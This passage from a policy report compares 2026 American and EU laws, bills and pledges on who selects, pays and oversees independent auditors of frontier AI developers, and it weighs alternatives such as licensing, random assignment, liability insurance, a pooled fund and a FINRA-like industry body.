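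Staggering the changes would help. If METR replaced two of its six people at Anthropic every six months, each would stay for 18 months, and four experienced colleagues would remain after every change. The newcomers should first examine some records without hearing how their colleagues had interpreted them, or they would overlook the same things.

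## Laws and pledges on who picks and pays AI auditors

Lawmakers limit how many years an accounting partner may serve the same client but have set no such limit for AI evaluators. The main American and European rules of December 2026 also leave developers free to choose who evaluates them. Most safeguards concern money, such as a ban on paying an auditor according to what it finds.

### The rules in December 2026

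California's governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 directs the state to designate organisations qualified to assess AI, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets rules for their conduct. Illinois went further in July with SB 315, which requires the largest developers to hire an auditor every year. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would do the same nationally and add verifiers licensed by the government.

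The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, made promises that are not legally binding. A dash in the table means no rule is known.

| Text and status | Who selects | Who pays | Conflicts and cooling-off | Rotation or term limit | What must be published | Who can stop or restrict a model |
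|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary code under a law in force) | Developer | – | Evaluators must be independent and qualified | None | Summaries of safety reports, where needed to address the risks | European Commission, under the AI Act |
| California SB 813 (law not yet in force) | Developer, if it wants a verifier | Developer, at market rates | No pay tied to results; no operational dependence on the developer | None | The state's criteria for verifiers, but not their findings | Nobody under this law |
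| California AB 1405 (law not yet in force) | Developer | Developer | No ties likely to impair judgement; no job talks during the audit; 12 months before auditing one's former work | None | The auditor's registration details, but not its findings | Nobody under this law |
| Illinois SB 315 (law not yet in force) | Developer | Developer | No financial interest in each other; no pay tied to results | None | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Nobody on the strength of an audit |
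| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developer, from licensed verifiers for the largest companies | Developer | As in Illinois for auditors; left to regulations for verifiers | None | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Secretary of Commerce |
| White House accord (pledge) | Presumably each company | Presumably each company | – | – | – | Nobody under the accord |

Developers that sign the EU's Code agree to let qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, as Koivula and Tlaie note. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search early and find no qualified evaluator. The second exception could apply often, because there are so few evaluators in the world.

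The White House accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI has said its November pilots support its commitments under the accord, although it chose all four assessors itself. A company can therefore claim progress on the pledge while still choosing its own assessors.

### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

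The auditor checks whether the company meets the law's requirements, chiefly that it publishes a safety framework and follows it. The framework must explain how the company sets danger thresholds, protects its models from theft and manages risks from internal use, but the company decides how strict to be. An honest auditor could therefore find that a company fully complies with a weak framework. This is a real possibility because Stelling and colleagues found most frameworks vague.

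The law's conflict-of-interest rule bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and from making payment depend on the results. It is unclear whether this would exclude Accenture from auditing Anthropic, because the law doesn't define a financial interest. Shares would surely count, but a joint business group that sells Anthropic's models might not. In their September letter, the researchers set a much stricter standard, rejecting any other significant commercial business.

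Auditors get access to everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can restrict note-taking and copying, and can require auditors to read material on its premises. Their report must name everyone who worked on the audit and disclose any conflicts of interest they have. The lead auditor must sign it, which puts their own reputation at risk, as well as the firm's, if the report is false.

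The auditor delivers the report to the developer, which then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify what it removes. The state agency and the Attorney General also receive the redacted copy. The audit provisions give the auditor no right to publish its own version or dispute a redaction in public, as METR can at Anthropic. To hide an embarrassing finding, a developer would have to call it a trade secret, and the Attorney General could object.

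The Attorney General alone enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audit provisions set no penalty for an auditor that is too lenient. They require the developer to hire an auditor every year but don't set the length of the contract, so the developer could decide after every report whether to rehire the auditor. The Italian accounting evidence pointed instead towards a long appointment that the client can't renew.

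### Auditors without compulsory audits in California

California has written rules for auditors but doesn't require developers to hire one. From 2029, anyone who sells or carries out an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law must first register with the Government Operations Agency. An existing California law requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so an evaluator that checked whether Anthropic follows its framework might have to register.

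AB 1405 has the most detailed conflict rules of the American texts. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor must decline a job if it has a financial, business or employment tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable audit fee doesn't count as such a tie. Accenture's business with Anthropic could well count, which makes this rule a better test of commercial ties than the Illinois rule. Auditors also can't assess systems that they helped to design or operate. Goodfire, for example, couldn't audit its own debugging work for OpenAI.

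A firm can't assign someone to an audit if that person had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the developer in the previous 12 months, but no cooling-off period applies to auditors who leave to work for the developer. The law only forbids them to seek or accept a job with the developer while they are working on the audit. An earlier draft would have made them wait 12 months after finishing, but legislators dropped this requirement. An auditor can therefore write a lenient report and seek a job with the developer as soon as the audit ends.

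Licensed accountants who follow their profession's independence standards don't have to meet these conflict rules separately. As a result, two auditors of the same developer could work under different rules.

The law gives some protection against pressure inside the auditing firm. Its employees can report violations to the state, and the firm can't punish them for it. An AI auditor in the position of Carmen Segarra, the New York bank examiner, could therefore go to the state. Auditors must also keep the evidence behind their results for ten years and list the gaps in their access. They give that list to the client, which doesn't have to publish it.

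SB 813 adds a higher status for some auditors. By 2028 the agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), called verifiers here, and procedures for suspending them. It must consider verifiers' expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), working groups that help identify the standards must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the technology, but their employers would benefit from standards that are easy to meet.

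The first version of SB 813 would have given verifiers far more influence (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The Attorney General would have designated private bodies for renewable three-year terms, with the power to certify models and withdraw certification. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

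Legislators removed that presumption. Under the final law, a court can consider an audit but doesn't have to accept its conclusion. This makes a certificate less valuable to developers, so they have less reason to buy a lenient one, but also less reason to seek an audit at all.

### Licensed verifiers

These laws are based on an idea that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls "regulatory markets". In this model, the government decides how safe AI should be and licenses private organisations to check it. Developers must buy this oversight but can choose among the licensed organisations, which compete for their business. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has argued for a related idea called "private governance", which the nonprofit Fathom turned into model legislation.

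*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), summarises the case for private verifiers before criticising it. The argument is that officials understand advanced models less well than the companies that build them, and that any detailed rule they write may soon be out of date. Private verifiers are closer to the technology and can change their tests without waiting for a new law. Competition should also encourage them to find better and cheaper methods.

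Connecticut has begun a pilot scheme that allows its consumer protection department to approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates help companies in court without fully protecting them from liability. Virginia has asked a commission to study the idea. These schemes differ in how much legal protection a certificate gives, but developers would typically select and pay the verifier in all of them.

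The most developed version is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July. In September it was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Under the bill, developers with revenue above $50 million that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would need a yearly outside compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed outside verifier.

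The verifier has a harder job than the auditor because it must judge whether the company's precautions are adequate. The bill defines adequate precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test closes the gap that a weak framework leaves in Illinois, but it also gives a verifier plenty of room to be lenient, because nobody can measure the benefits or the risk precisely.

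Each assessment would follow a fixed timetable:

1. At least every six months, the verifier sends its report to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce at the same time.
2. The developer has 14 days to explain in writing how it will fix any problems.
3. The verifier has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those steps are enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a response that includes this opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

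Sending the report to the developer and the government at the same time prevents the developer from negotiating over a draft that the government hasn't seen, unless the developer and the auditor discuss the findings beforehand. If officials think a redaction goes too far, the Under Secretary can read the full text and decide. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings. This is closer to the repeat measurements in Gujarat than anything in the state laws, though the bill doesn't require a random share of assessments to be repeated.

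A verifier could not stop a release, but it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. The Secretary could renew the final order only after a new finding (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Because the verifier could only refer a risk to the Secretary, a clean report would be less valuable to the developer than if the verifier could veto the release itself.

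According to the same summary, the bill would override state rules on auditing frontier AI, including Illinois's law. If Congress passed the bill before 2028, Illinois's audits might never begin. States could still regulate how businesses use AI, and SB 813's voluntary scheme might survive because it imposes no duty on developers.

### The most lenient verifier

Critics object that developers will hire whichever verifier is least demanding. LawAI's essay describes letting developers choose and pay their verifiers as a key design flaw. Competition among verifiers could then make verification worse, because a verifier that finds more problems than its rivals loses clients.

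Defenders answer that the government controls which verifiers can compete. Under the FRONTIER Act, an applicant for a licence would have to submit its methods and show that it is independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would have to find every element of the applicant's plan adequate. A developer could still choose the least demanding licensed verifier, but that verifier would have met the government's requirements.

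The government could also revoke the licence, and the FRONTIER Act requires it to do so if the verifier loses its independence, departs seriously from its plan, relies on obsolete methods or approves models that turn out to have inadequate safeguards. The verifier can keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer ignored, which gives it a strong reason to report problems in writing.

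How well this works depends on how often the government discovers leniency. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a verifier's licence is worth $30 million in future profit and that a reputation for leniency would bring in another $4 million. If the government catches a lenient verifier with probability *p* and always revokes its licence, leniency pays as long as

4 > 30*p*,

or whenever *p* is below about 13 per cent. If the government revokes only half of the licences it should, the chance of discovery has to reach about 27 per cent to have the same effect.

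Officials may well hesitate to revoke a verifier's licence. If there are only three licensed verifiers and one of them serves two of the largest developers, revoking its licence could leave those companies with no one able to assess them. The bill accounts for a shortage by starting the duty to hire a verifier only a year after the government has licensed one with spare capacity. The Government Accountability Office would also report each year on the number of verifiers and their independence.

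The larger problem is that the government would usually learn a verifier had been too lenient only after something went wrong, and catastrophes are rare even when precautions are poor. The refundable payments in Bova et al.'s model had the same weakness. In Gujarat, too, the threat of losing a certificate did little to stop false reports while plants chose and paid their auditors.

Licensing can set a minimum standard for verifiers, but developers still decide which of the verifiers that meet it stay in business. If the few very large developers all avoid a strict verifier, it can keep its licence for years and earn nothing from it.

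The bill would shield verifiers from most lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. The shield may keep careful organisations in the field, but it removes much of what a lenient verifier stands to lose. It also appears not to cover lawsuits by developers over harsh reports, since it concerns losses from a catastrophe, not from a delayed release. If so, a verifier would face more legal risk from being strict than from being careless.

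The licensing agency could draw a verifier at random from its list, rather than let the developer choose, and charge the developer a fixed fee, much as Gujarat's pollution regulator has done since 2015. The bill would already have the Under Secretary oversee licensed verifiers and collect registration fees from developers, so this would be a modest addition. Random assignment would work only once the list had enough verifiers to make the draw meaningful.

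### Other ways to choose and pay

LawAI's essay proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. Developers could still shop around for a cheap policy, but an insurer that underestimates a developer's risks has to pay for the resulting damage from its own capital. It therefore has a reason to examine the developer carefully or hire someone who will, whereas a verifier that issues a lenient certificate doesn't have to pay for the damage.

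Insurers have done this kind of work before. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery and killed one person. As Koivula and Tlaie recount, more than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which became the first of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies. Boilers suited this arrangement because each explosion did limited damage, and there were enough explosions for inspectors to learn their causes.

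The worst AI risks are different, because one disaster could bankrupt the insurer. Suppose an insurer has $5 billion in capital and a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer can lose at most its capital, so its expected loss is only $5 million a year. It would not insist on a precaution costing $20 million a year, even if it removed the whole risk. Koivula and Tlaie also see the systemic and global nature of AI risks as an obstacle to relying on insurers, and they want clear liability laws first.

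In their 2025 proposal, Koivula and Tlaie put more weight on a pooled fund. Leading developers would each contribute about 0.05 per cent of what they invest in general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million per company at 2025 investment levels. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Based on cost estimates by Brundage and colleagues, the money would cover several multi-year engagements at each developer at the same time.

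Under the proposal, assessors would also have to meet published requirements on experience and security, and they would have a protected channel for reporting interference. After a set period, the fund would rotate assessors who work with a single company, as the United Kingdom does with auditors of listed companies. Rotation has had mixed results in accounting, so central selection and payment are probably the more valuable parts of the proposal.

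The fund's weakness is that developers would contribute voluntarily. If five companies supplied equal shares, one that disliked its assessor's report could threaten to withdraw a fifth of the budget. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an association of the developers, to provide the initial money, which would give the companies influence while the fund's rules were being written. A compulsory levy would remove the threat of withdrawal, but none of the American laws or bills compared here creates one.

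A government could do the most sensitive testing itself. Judging whether a model helps someone build a nuclear weapon requires secrets that no private verifier should hold, and a public laboratory doesn't depend on developers for contracts. A law could also give the laboratory the access that the British and American institutes now have to ask for. But the government would have to recruit experts, and developers can pay them far more.

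Developers could also fund an industry body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that supervises brokerage firms in the United States. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA and pay its fees. It writes rules for its members, inspects them and can fine or expel them, and the SEC oversees it. An AI version could assign evaluators to developers, set the evaluators' fees and discipline both. It could hire specialists at industry salaries, which a government laboratory would struggle to do.

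FINRA, however, has thousands of member firms, so it can punish one without endangering its budget. A similar body for AI would depend on a handful of developers for most of its technical knowledge, and each would supply a large share of its income. Government oversight would have to be strong enough to stop the developers from writing the rules for their own evaluators.
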